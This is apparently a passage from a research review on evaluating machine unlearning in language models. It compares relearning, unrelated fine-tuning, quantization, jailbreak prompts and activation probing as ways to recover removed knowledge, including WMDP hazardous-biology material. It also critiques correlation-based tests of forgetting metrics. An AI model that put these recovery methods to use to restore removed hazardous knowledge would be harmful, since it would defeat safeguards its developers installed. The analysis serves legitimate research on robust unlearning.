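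One clear advantage of Wang and colleagues' approach is that a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, whereas relearning may raise a score by teaching the model something new. If Hindi sentences that contain no biology raise ELM's accuracy from 30 to 57 per cent, the 30 was a poor measure of the knowledge left in the model, and it makes sense to hold that against the score. Once the Hindi prompt is known, though, there is little reason to keep reporting the 30 alone. Dorna and colleagues' approach is then the practical one, provided the evaluator tests the retain model on the same prompts with the same number of tries. If there is no retain model, the result needs at least a correction for guessing.

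## How much do the scores change when the weights change?

Unlike a new prompt, fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching the model the answers. The likelihood of this depends on what the attacker gives the model, which differs across four interventions that researchers have tried.

| Intervention | What the model receives | How a score could rise without any recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning on the forget set | Some or all of the removed text | The model learns the answers afresh |
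| Relearning on related text | Text on the same subject that lacks the answers | The model infers or guesses answers from the new text |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Text on other subjects | The model regains the habit of answering in the expected form |
| Quantization | No data, only rounded weights | Chance effects of the rounding |

Researchers use the word "benign" differently. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use "benign relearning" for training on related text that lacks the answers. Dorna and colleagues use "benign intervention" for further training on any data outside the forget set, including text unrelated to the subject.

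### Relearning on forget-set examples

Fine-tuning on a small amount of forget-set text can undo unlearning. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make Zephyr-7B forget the WMDP biology material, then fine-tuned it for a single pass over 20, 40 or 60 forget-set samples. The model again answered hazardous questions much as it had before unlearning. New learning may explain part of this recovery but probably not all of it, because so few samples could hardly contain the answers to all of WMDP's biology questions. WMDP has no retain model that would show how much new learning contributed.

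In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from Enron, the former American energy company, and then applied 19 unlearning methods. The test questions ask for a private detail about a named person, and the score is the percentage of replies that contain the correct detail. They asked the questions once after unlearning and again after fine-tuning the model on 50 examples. They repeated the test with the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's fictitious authors. Each method had to unlearn only a fifth of the private data, and the table gives the results for that fifth.

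| Model | Emails, direct question | Emails, after fine-tuning | TOFU, direct question | TOFU, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5 | 60.6 | 42.5 | 41.8 |
| Retain model | 0.02 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 54.3 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 56.8 | 6.0 | 38.1 |
| DPO (prefers a refusal to the true answer) | 0.0 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 18.3 | not reported | not reported |

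Fine-tuning raised NPO's score on the emails from 0.5 to 56.8 per cent. It also quadrupled the score of the model that was never unlearned and raised the retain model's to 13.1 per cent, perhaps because a work email address is often easy to guess from a name. NPO's rise alone therefore doesn't show how much of the unlearning was reversed. A fairer measure sets the retain model at 0 and the never-unlearned model at 100, both before and after fine-tuning. On that scale, NPO rose from 3 to 92.

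The same calculation for TOFU raises NPO's figure from 14 to 91. However, recovery was only 17.4 per cent on the four fifths of the TOFU details that NPO was not meant to remove, whereas the two parts of the email data recovered about equally. If the fine-tuning examples overlapped with the tested fifth, some of the 38.1 per cent is new learning.

RMU's recovery rate of 18.3 per cent is close to the retain model's, but this is unimpressive because unlearning had badly damaged the model. Its score on questions about the retained news articles had fallen from 27.4 to 8.4. It was also fine-tuned for ten passes over the 50 examples, compared with three for the retain model, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues call the recovery rate unstable and sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning samples. NPO with an added penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions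 recovered 64.6 per cent when it had unlearned a fifth of the emails and 38.3 per cent when it had unlearned half, though NPO without the penalty recovered about 57 per cent in both cases.

### Related text that lacks the answers

To keep the model from learning the answers anew, Hu and colleagues required that the relearning text contain no direct answer to any test question. In an earlier test, researchers had retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it questions that the books answer, such as who Harry's friends are. Hu and colleagues also checked their rule on several tasks by taking a model that had never learned the material and training it on the relearning text alone.

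For one of these tasks, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on TOFU and used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of the dataset's authors. They then trained the unlearned model on question-answer pairs that mention only one book by each author, and tested it on the titles of the other books. An attack succeeds if the reply contains the exact title. One question was what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had written besides *Promise by the Seine*. The model's answer was *Le Petit Sultan* before unlearning and "Tensor Law" afterward. After fifteen steps of relearning, the answer was another invented title. After thirty steps it was *Le Petit Sultan* again, and after forty-eight it was "Promise by the River Algiers", a distortion of the title in the relearning text.

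The success rate followed the same pattern. For a model unlearned for 30 steps, it fell from 40 per cent after 30 steps of relearning to 30 per cent after 48 and 20 per cent after 60, so an evaluator who tried only one length of relearning could badly underestimate what the attack recovers. With lighter unlearning, the success rate exceeded 70 per cent. The control model, trained only on the relearning text, never produced a title.

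To test relearning of copied text, Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the excerpt, and then trained the model on general facts that GPT-4 had written about the main characters. They gave the model the first 40 words of each of 15 passages and computed ROUGE-L on its continuation. Relearning raised the score well above the unlearned level, with the largest increases after unlearning by gradient ascent and NPO, and the model completed at least one sentence word for word. The control's score barely changed, from 0.145 before training on the facts to 0.141 after.

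The WMDP experiment uses a looser score. Hu and colleagues chose 15 questions, had GPT-4 write general background on the questions' subjects from public articles, and used a second filter to remove any text that gave an answer. They then asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the four options, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10 for how well it answered. Gradient ascent had lowered the average to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2.

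A repeat of the test on Zephyr-7B used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The original model scored 5.92. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO lowered the score to between 1.0 and 1.7, and relearning raised it back to between 5.1 and 5.2 in all three cases.

Some of that rise must come from restored fluency. The unlearned models often wrote broken text, which gets the lowest rating whatever the model knows, and a fluent reply can get a good rating despite containing errors. Multiple-choice accuracy avoids this problem, and Hu and colleagues report it for a model unlearned by gradient ascent. Accuracy was 24.7 per cent after unlearning, 25.1 after training on gibberish, 43.8 after training on related text in German and 47.8 after training on related text in English. Training on gibberish barely changed accuracy, so the subject of the text made the difference.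 However, training on related text might help any model choose between four options, and the controls do not cover WMDP, so the model may have gained a few of those points by learning something new.

A small experiment with lists of names suggests why relearning on related text works. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony" so that "Mark" never followed. As the model became more likely to write "Anthony", it also became more likely to write "Mark". After 17 steps of relearning, the pair returned in 100 per cent of tests if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23 per cent if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. According to Hu and colleagues, gradient ascent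 and NPO leave the association between the tokens in place, so relearning one can bring back the other.

### Unrelated text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects could restore most of the capabilities that RMU had removed. Ten examples on other subjects cannot teach a model virology, so new learning is unlikely to explain the recovery.

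In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) directly compared fine-tuning on forget-set text with fine-tuning on unrelated text. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP's biology material. For in-domain relearning, they fine-tuned each unlearned model on the forget set for 100 steps of four samples. For out-of-domain fine-tuning, they used 250 steps of 32 samples from one of three ordinary tasks: school arithmetic (GSM8K), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and judging whether a film review is favourable (SST-2). They repeated the comparison between NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the percentage of WMDP multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

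| Method | After unlearning | Forget-set text | Arithmetic | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36 | 69 | 60 | 70 | 53 | 36 |
| RMU | 32 | 79 | 32 | 35 | 36 | 29 |

Training the NPO model on eight thousand sentence pairs with no biology in them raised its accuracy as much as training it on four hundred samples of the forget set. The 33-point rise can therefore be explained without new learning, which might have seemed to account for part of it if forget-set text had been the only attack. The RMU model, by contrast, recovered almost all of its lost accuracy after training on forget-set text but almost none after training on unrelated text.

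The Llama results show the same contrast, but more weakly. Across all twelve methods, relearning on the forget set did more damage than the other tasks. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally withstood it better than RMU and its relative Representation Rerouting. Unrelated fine-tuning could reverse that advantage, as it did for NPO over RMU. Developers would therefore want different tests depending on whether they expect customers to fine-tune a model for their own purposes or fear deliberate attempts to recover the unlearned material.

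RMU's stability under unrelated text is hard to reconcile with Łucki and colleagues' result. Fan, Wang and colleagues trained on far more examples than Łucki and colleagues did, yet recovered far less. Their three tasks have short, fixed answers, and other kinds of unrelated text could have a quite different effect. Until somebody tests both sets of examples on the same model, RMU's 32 to 36 per cent is best read as resistance to these three tasks. Hu and colleagues' result with gibberish needs similar caution, because gibberish had no effect after gradient ascent, while ordinary sentences had a large effect after NPO.

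### Quantization

Quantization gives the model no data of any kind. Developers use it to fit a model into less memory, by storing each weight with 8 or 4 bits where the original might use 16. With $N$ bits, the simplest version rounds each weight $w$ in a block to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

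Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this rounding can reverse unlearning. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with two ways of protecting the retained knowledge, to the MUSE news articles and Harry Potter novels, and computed the MUSE scores before and after rounding. These are the results on the news articles, with the full-precision score first and the 4-bit score second.

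| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | KnowMem on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | −99.8 → −99.8 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retain model | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 0.0 → −2.2 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 40.4 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 87.1 → −99.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 |
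| NPO | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 14.5 → −71.6 | 0.0 → 27.9 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 107.2 → −99.8 | 38.6 → 48.2 |

After rounding, the model unlearned using NPO with retain-set training scores almost the same as the rounded model that never went through unlearning. Its score on the retained articles also rises to match that model's 48.2, so rounding removed the side effects of unlearning along with the forgetting. The retain model's scores hardly rise, so rounding does not inflate scores by itself. The size of the reversal depends on the score. VerbMem rises from 0 to 33.2, and PrivLeak moves from a value that indicates strong over-unlearning to that of a model just trained on the articles. KnowMem rises by only 5.3 points because unlearning had not lowered it much.

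Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning makes only small changes to the weights, and rounding erases most of them. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, compared with $3\times10^{-4}$ for training Llama-3-8B, and the retain-set term limits the changes further. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a block whose largest weight is 200, which makes the step between rounded values 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3.5 to 4.0, both values round to 0 at 4 bits and the change is lost. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so the change survives. A change smaller than the step can survive if the weight is near the edge of its rounding interval, so Zhang and colleagues are a little too strict in writing that a change must exceed the step. If weights lie at random positions within their intervals, a change of 0.5 moves 2 per cent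 of them into a different interval at 4 bits and 32 per cent at 8 bits. In line with this, 8-bit rounding left most of the unlearned models' scores close to their full-precision values. Two 4-bit methods that tune the rounding on general text gave about the same recovery as simple rounding.

Zhang and colleagues report that unlearning methods with some protection for the retained knowledge kept 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit rounding. The second percentage appears to use the rounded original model as its baseline, and the first the unrounded one. In one of their examples, on the Harry Potter novels, retention rises from 13 to 89 per cent. The 89 comes from dividing the rounded unlearned model's VerbMem, 75.6, by the *rounded* original's, 85.3. Dividing by the unrounded original's 99.8 would give 76 per cent. The choice of baseline makes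 a larger difference on the news articles, where rounding lowered the original model's VerbMem much more. Retention rises with either baseline, but the 83 per cent measures how closely the two rounded models match, not how much of the original knowledge came back.

If knowledge returns after rounding because the unlearning updates are small, larger updates should survive it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with learning rates of $5\times10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$, applied only to the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. On the novels, NPO with retain-set training had reached a VerbMem of 66.0 after 4-bit rounding, but with the larger updates it stayed at 0. The larger updates also lowered the score on retained knowledge, 46.1 against 57.0 before rounding. Gradient ascent with retain-set training also held up better under rounding with the larger updates, but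 its accuracy on a test of truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2 per cent.

Rounding the weights does not always bring back unlearned material. Fan, Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect for NPO on the novels, where 4-bit rounding raised KnowMem from 2.1 to 30.3. For RMU on the same novels, rounding lowered KnowMem from 24.4 to 8.2, but KnowMem on the retained material also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the rounded model was worse overall. On WMDP, 4-bit rounding left NPO's accuracy at 28 per cent and changed RMU's from 27 to 26. One possible reason is that the WMDP runs made larger updates, since Fan, Wang and colleagues tried learning rates up to five times MUSE's. The choice of score may also matter, because multiple-choice accuracy does not measure the return of memorised wording, which is where rounding had its largest effect on MUSE.

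### Multiple-choice accuracy and open answers

The form of the question can change how much knowledge a model appears to recover as much as the attack does. Hu and colleagues took a version of Zephyr-7B that had been unlearned with RMU, retrained it on related text, and scored it in two ways.

| Stage | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | GPT-4 rating of open answers (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8 | 5.92 |
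| After RMU | 30.9 | 1.89 |
| After relearning | 48.1 | 2.24 |
| After resetting the altered layer and relearning | 40.3 | 4.84 |

After RMU, relearning recovered 83 per cent of the lost accuracy but only 9 per cent of the lost answer quality, because the model mostly repeated a single token when it had to write. When Hu and colleagues first zeroed the weights of the layer that RMU had corrupted, the same relearning recovered 45 per cent of the accuracy and 73 per cent of the answer quality. Someone who looked only at open answers would have judged RMU robust to relearning without this reset. The reset requires knowing which layer the developer altered, but an attacker with the weights can try each layer in turn.

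In that experiment, multiple-choice accuracy revealed knowledge that open answers hid. Fan, Wang and colleagues found the reverse in models that nobody had yet attacked. They asked WMDP questions without options, showed the model two examples of the expected answer format, and used a separate language model to judge whether each reply implied the correct answer. They call the share of such replies the entailment score (ES, not to be confused with Extraction Strength). Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.70 before unlearning, 0.16 after RMU and 0.38 after ELM. After RMU, the model still answered about one open question in six correctly, and a lucky guess is much less likely on an open question than on a multiple-choice one. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 27 per cent, practically the level of guessing, so that score alone would suggest that the model had no relevant knowledge left.

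Multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate success by making damage look like selective forgetting. NPO's accuracy was 28 per cent, about the same as RMU's, and its entailment score was only 0.02. But its reply to a sample question was one meaningless string repeated many times. The scores it gave to the letters A to D had all fallen to similarly low values, so its choice among them carried little information. RMU kept these scores closer to the original model's and mainly changed their order. On Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO and RMU models scored 72 and 76 per cent on MMLU, but the NPO model solved none of the arithmetic problems and the RMU model solved 90 per cent.

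### Training a model to resist relearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues propose to anticipate the attack during unlearning. Their method borrows sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique for training models whose loss changes little when the weights move slightly. If $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

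The inner step looks for the small weight change $\delta$, of size at most $\rho$, that would do most to bring the knowledge back. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model has still forgotten after that change. To a first approximation the worst change points along the gradient of the forget loss, and the forget term becomes

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

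The added term penalises how steeply the loss changes with the weights. Ordinary NPO may stop at a point where an attacker can restore the answers with a small weight change, while SAM favours a flat region where such a change has little effect. Any guarantee covers only changes up to $\rho$, and an attacker can keep training beyond that.

Fan, Jia and colleagues report that SAM and related smoothing methods consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and also helped against jailbreak prompts. Fan, Wang and colleagues compared twelve methods and found broadly similar results. NPO held up better under both forget-set relearning and unrelated fine-tuning when it was combined with SAM or with a penalty designed to keep later fine-tuning from undoing the unlearning. TAR, which simulates tampering attacks during training, also held up better than plain NPO in both cases. RMU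 with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the activations where SAM perturbs the weights, showed no consistent gain over plain RMU.

Methods that resisted attacks often made the model less capable. TAR did much worse than RMU on tasks that require the model to write an answer. Another method, IDK+AP, trains the model to refuse forget-set questions and to answer retained ones. Jailbreak prompts barely lowered its score, and it ranked above DPO for overall robustness, but it ranked last of the twelve methods on forgetting and usefulness combined.

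## Do scores keep their order when models are attacked?

When a forgetting score rises under attack, the unlearning may have been shallow, the model may have learned something new, or the score may be a poor measure. Wang and colleagues tried to identify poor measures by testing five scores under the same attacks on the same models. They assume that a good score depends on the knowledge held in a model's weights rather than on surface behaviour that an attacker can change. An attack that changes only surface behaviour may raise or lower a good score, but the models with the highest scores before the attack should still have the highest scores afterwards.

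They measure this regularity with the Pearson correlation coefficient. If model $i$ scores $b_i$ before the attack and $a_i$ after it, and $\bar b$ and $\bar a$ are the averages over all models, the coefficient is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2\;\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation equals 1 if the points $(b_i,a_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is close to 0 if a linear fit on the earlier scores doesn't help predict the later ones. Its square is the share of the variation in the later scores that the linear fit accounts for. A stricter test would require $a_i=b_i$ for every model. Wang and colleagues consider that unrealistic for such different attacks, and regard a linear relationship as more reasonable but still rigorous, because it preserves the ranking of the models.

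### The causal argument

Wang and colleagues justify their test with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has five parts: the knowledge in the weights ($K$), the metric, or score ($M$), the model's behaviour ($B$), the attack, or intervention ($I$), and superficial behaviour ($S$), meaning habits such as refusing, which affect a reply without affecting what the model knows. The known arrows are

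$$K\rightarrow M,\qquad K\rightarrow B,\qquad I\rightarrow S\rightarrow B.$$

A model's knowledge ($K$) affects both its score and its answers. An attack ($I$) changes the model's habits, which change its answers. The argument assumes that the attack leaves knowledge untouched, so there is no arrow from $I$ to $K$. Wang and colleagues want to find out whether the score also responds to the changes in behaviour.

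If two models know a fact equally well but one has learned to refuse the question, the refusing model might have a ROUGE score of 0 and the other 0.9. A jailbreak prompt that gets past the refusal brings both to 0.9. Neither model's knowledge has changed, so the rise from 0 to 0.9 must come from superficial behaviour. Across many models, such scores rise a lot for some and not at all for others, which lowers the correlation between scores before and after the attack.

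The graph supports a stronger prediction than the one Wang and colleagues test. If a score depends only on knowledge, and the attack doesn't change that knowledge, the score should not change at all. Wang and colleagues accept any linear relationship between scores before and after the attack, so a score can change as long as it follows the same rule for every model.

Wang and colleagues also assume the arrow from $K$ to $M$, meaning that knowledge affects all their candidate scores to some degree. A correlation between two readings of the same score cannot check this. For example, the number of letters in a model's name does not depend on what the model knows, but it would pass every one of their tests with a correlation of 1 because it is the same in both readings.

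### The models and the attacks

The five candidates are perplexity, ROUGE-L, Exact Memorization (EM), Extraction Strength (ES) and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's predictions. Wang and colleagues wanted scores that are simple to compute on any task without specially written prompts, so they left out multiple-choice accuracy, grading by GPT and any score that needs a retain model.

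They fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on TOFU, then unlearned 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data with each of four methods (gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and training on "I don't know" replies), which gave 24 combinations. For each score, they calculated one correlation for the forget set and another for retained data. The retained data consisted of 400 examples kept out of unlearning, because a developer cannot in practice check everything a model is supposed to keep.

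The results for the jailbreak attack are averages over two fixed prompts. One tells the model to answer the question without apologising. The other asks the model to begin by declaring that it knows the answer, and supplies that declaration as the start of the reply.

The probing attack bypasses the model's output, using a technique called the tuned lens. A linear decoder converts the activations at one layer into predictions of the next token, and the evaluator computes the five scores from those predictions. Wang and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each of three layers, spaced from about a third of the way up the network to the top, and averaged the scores over the layers. They trained each decoder for five passes over all of TOFU, including the forget set.

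For relearning, they fine-tuned each unlearned model for one pass over the forget set, at the learning rate of the original fine-tuning.

Token noising is an odder test, meant to simulate errors in real data. Wang and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the tokens in each text, with a minimum of one, with random tokens. They then scored the unlearned models as though the damaged text were the correct answer. The procedure doesn't change the models' weights, and most of its effect comes from changing the text they are scored against.

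### The correlations

The table gives the correlation on the forget set first and the correlation on retained data second.

| Score | Jailbreak prompts | Probing | Relearning | Token noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.729 / −0.009 | 0.696 / 0.121 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| KL divergence | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.718 / −0.009 | 0.677 / 0.096 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| EM | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.907 / 0.929 | 0.651 / 0.563 | 0.914 / 0.905 |
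| ES | 0.994 / 0.984 | 0.922 / 0.840 | 0.755 / 0.683 | 0.961 / 0.973 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.562 / 0.909 | 0.543 / 0.875 | 0.401 / 0.347 | 0.969 / 0.886 |

Relearning disturbed the scores most. Even for ES, the most stable of the five metrics, a linear fit on the scores before relearning explains only 57 per cent of the variation in the scores afterwards on the forget set. For ROUGE-L, it explains 16 per cent.

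ROUGE-L had the lowest forget-set correlation under three of the four attacks. Its weakness under jailbreak prompts fits the refusal example, since a prompt that forbids apologies should raise ROUGE-L a lot after refusal training but hardly at all after gradient ascent has badly damaged the model. On retained data, where refusals are less common, its correlation under jailbreak prompts was 0.909. Wang and colleagues write that ROUGE-L was also the least robust score under token noising, but on the forget set its correlation was slightly higher than that of ES and clearly higher than that of EM.

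ES came fourth of the five under jailbreak prompts, though the gap is tiny and probably due to how the scores are computed. Perplexity, KL divergence and EM are all computed by feeding the model the correct answer token by token, so the wording of the prompt matters much less after the first few words. ES requires the model to finish the answer by itself, so a change of prompt is more likely to affect the score. The near-perfect correlation of KL divergence also illustrates the untested assumption in the causal argument. KL divergence is large for a model that has forgotten a few authors and larger still for one that unlearning has wrecked, so it can be perfectly stable without being a good measure of how much knowledge either model retains.

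Under probing, ES led on the forget set, but by only 0.014 over EM, and EM led on retained data by 0.088. Wang and colleagues describe ES as notably better than perplexity and EM under both relearning and probing. Their results support this for perplexity, but for EM they support it only under relearning.

They recommend ES based on these results, and Dorna and colleagues also ranked it first in a different set of tests. Wang and colleagues then compared unlearning methods by forgetting alone. They mixed each unlearned model's weights with the original model's, using the largest share of unlearned weights that kept at least 90 or 95 per cent of the original ES on retained data. On Llama-2-7B with the 5 per cent forget set, this reversed the order of gradient ascent and NPO, as forget-set ES rose from 0 to 0.70 for gradient ascent and from 0.09 to 0.11 for NPO.

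### Stable order, wrong level

The correlation between scores before and after an attack does not depend on the level of the scores. Suppose three unlearned models have ES scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and an attack raises them to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The correlation is 1. Yet if the attack added no knowledge, the first scores greatly overstated how much each model had forgotten. A developer who released the best of the three because it scored 0.1 would then have made a serious mistake.

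Something similar happened with ES under token noising, in the other direction. As with the invented answer about Ilse Varga, one wrong prediction late in a sentence can reduce ES to 0.2 while EM stays at 0.9. A random word in the answer key has this effect even on a model that has memorised the original perfectly, because the model has no way to predict it. In general, a random token at position $j$ of an answer with $|y|$ tokens limits the score to

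$$\text{ES}\le 1-\frac{j}{|y|}.$$

This limit averages just under a half over all positions. The average is lower for long answers, which contain several random tokens, because the last one sets the limit. This fits Wang and colleagues' plot of ES, where the axis runs to 1 for scores before noising but only to 0.5 for scores after it. The highest scores must have fallen by about half or more, yet the correlation was still 0.961. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), which also uses ES, warns that a single late mismatch distorts the score.

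Wang and colleagues' criterion suits their main purpose of deciding which of several unlearning methods works best, because the order of the models matters more for that than the level of their scores. It is less suited to their concern that existing scores can indicate complete removal when a model still holds the knowledge, because a correlation does not detect scores that overstate removal by the same amount for every model. An evaluator who has to approve or reject one particular model would also need the size of the change, for example the average of $a_i-b_i$ over the models.

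A Pearson correlation guarantees that the order is unchanged only when it is exactly 1. At 0.755, many pairs of models could have changed places. The coefficient can also drop when the order stays the same, because an attack may compress the high scores so that the points lie on a curve. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its position in the ranking, would have tested order directly.

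### Attacks that add knowledge

The causal argument works only for attacks that don't change what the model knows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling jailbreaking and probing the more appropriate tests and writing that these two results should receive the main attention. They include relearning and token noising because they are also interested more broadly in how models behave under different conditions.

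The case for ES is weaker because its clear advantage over EM comes from relearning and token noising, which Wang and colleagues consider less suitable attacks. Under relearning, ES's correlations are higher by about 0.10 on the forget set and 0.12 on retained data. Under token noising, they are higher by 0.05 and 0.07. For jailbreaking and probing, the four correlations average 0.96 for EM and 0.93 for ES. On the forget set alone, the averages are 0.95 for EM and 0.96 for ES.

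Relearning on the forget set invalidates the causal argument, because it teaches the model the answers that the scores test for. If three unlearned models retain 0, 30 and 60 per cent of the forget set, one pass of fine-tuning might bring all three to about 90 per cent, with small differences due to chance. Even a score that measured knowledge perfectly would then hardly correlate with its earlier values. A low correlation after relearning is therefore weak evidence against a score. A high correlation may even count slightly against it, if the score kept the old differences between models only because it did not yet fully reflect what they had just learned. ES could have gained its lead this way, since a single pass may teach a model many of an answer's tokens before it can complete the whole answer exactly.

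Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, raise the objection against unlearning research more widely. They report that some evaluations introduce substantial new information into the model, which can obscure how well the unlearning worked. Wang and colleagues find relearning attractive because a properly unlearned model should be hard to retrain on the removed material. That is a reasonable demand on a model, but it does not imply that a good score should stay in line with its earlier values when the retraining succeeds.

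Probing leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but the scores depend on both the model and the decoder. The decoder was trained on all 4,000 of TOFU's question-answer pairs, including those the model was meant to forget. If it maps Llama-2-7B's 4,096 activation values directly to the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 131 million weights of its own. In the original tuned lens, the decoder learns to imitate the model's final predictions, which would teach it little that the unlearned model does not already express. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they did the same or trained the decoder to predict the actual next word of each answer, which could have taught it some of the forgotten answers. Training the decoder on the retain set alone would have avoided this problem.

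The jailbreak prompts are the cleanest of the four tests because they add no knowledge, but they are weak. Both are fixed templates that don't adapt to the question or to the model's previous reply. The fall in ROUGE-L's correlation indicates that they changed some models' answers, but a score can easily keep its order under two mild prompts and lose it under a stronger one. If other unlearned models have gaps as specific as ELM's weakness to Hindi filler, two English templates would miss most of them. Wang and colleagues recommend testing more scores against many more attacks.

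### The effect of pooling

Wang and colleagues compute each correlation over all 24 combinations at once, to even out the peculiarities of particular models and methods. They do not discuss that when groups of models differ greatly in average score, those differences alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose an attack changes the scores of three Phi-1.5 models from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and those of three Llama models from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The attack has reversed the order within each group, but the correlation over all six models is 0.81, higher than any correlation found under relearning.

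Before unlearning, the two language models in the experiment had different average ES on retained data, 0.44 for Phi-1.5 and 0.83 for Llama-2-7B. Scores after unlearning also varied by method. In Wang and colleagues' results without calibration, gradient ascent lowered ES to zero on the forget set for both language models and all three forget-set sizes, and to practically zero on retained data. NPO on Llama-2-7B left forget-set scores of 0.09 to 0.16 and retained scores of 0.50 to 0.69. If the correlation test used the same models, a quarter of its points started at or near zero. A collapsed model stays at zero under a jailbreak prompt, so several such points raise the correlation even if the score is poor at ordering models that still work.

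Perplexity is even more exposed to this. Wang and colleagues plot its logarithm on an axis that runs to 200. A model that spread its guesses evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a log perplexity of 10.4 per token. If the plotted values are averages per token, as in the usual definition, those far above 10 can only come from models that unlearning has wrecked. One such model can dominate the correlation. If an attack reverses the order of four working models, changing their values from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, but leaves a wrecked model at 200, the correlation is still 0.9997.

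The collapsed models may also explain why perplexity did badly under relearning. After one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, the axis for log perplexity runs only to 5, so any models with extreme values must have returned to the ordinary range. Points that are far apart before the attack and close together after it lower a Pearson correlation. ES and EM always lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot take such extreme values. Part of the advantage of ES over perplexity could therefore come from its limited range and from the decision to include collapsed models. Reporting a separate correlation for each language model, without the collapsed models, would show how large that part is.

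The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only 24 points. Under relearning, ES has a correlation of 0.75, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.89, and EM has a correlation of 0.65, with an interval of about 0.34 to 0.83. These intervals treat the models as independent. Both scores come from the same models, so the difference between them is more certain than the intervals suggest, but it could still be due to chance. The evidence against ROUGE-L is stronger, because its correlations were much lower than those of the other scores under jailbreaking, probing and relearning.

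All four methods in the pool train on what the model outputs. Wang and colleagues include RMU, which scrambles activations instead, in their comparison of methods but not in their test of the scores. RMU would have been the most informative case for probing, because a decoder attached below the scrambled layers might still recover the answers.

### Sensitivity to wording

Wang and colleagues also computed ES on both TOFU's original question-answer pairs and the paraphrases TOFU supplies. This is a further test of ES, though they did not treat it as an attack. Paraphrasing does not change the model, so it fits the causal argument better than relearning does.

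The change in wording lowered ES sharply even before any unlearning. On the three forget sets, Llama-2-7B's ES was 0.77–0.83 with the original wording and 0.31–0.41 with the paraphrases. For Phi-1.5, it fell from 0.53–0.60 to 0.16–0.24. These models had trained on every answer and still knew the facts. ES fell because it counts only exact continuations, and the models had memorised the original wording, not the paraphrases.

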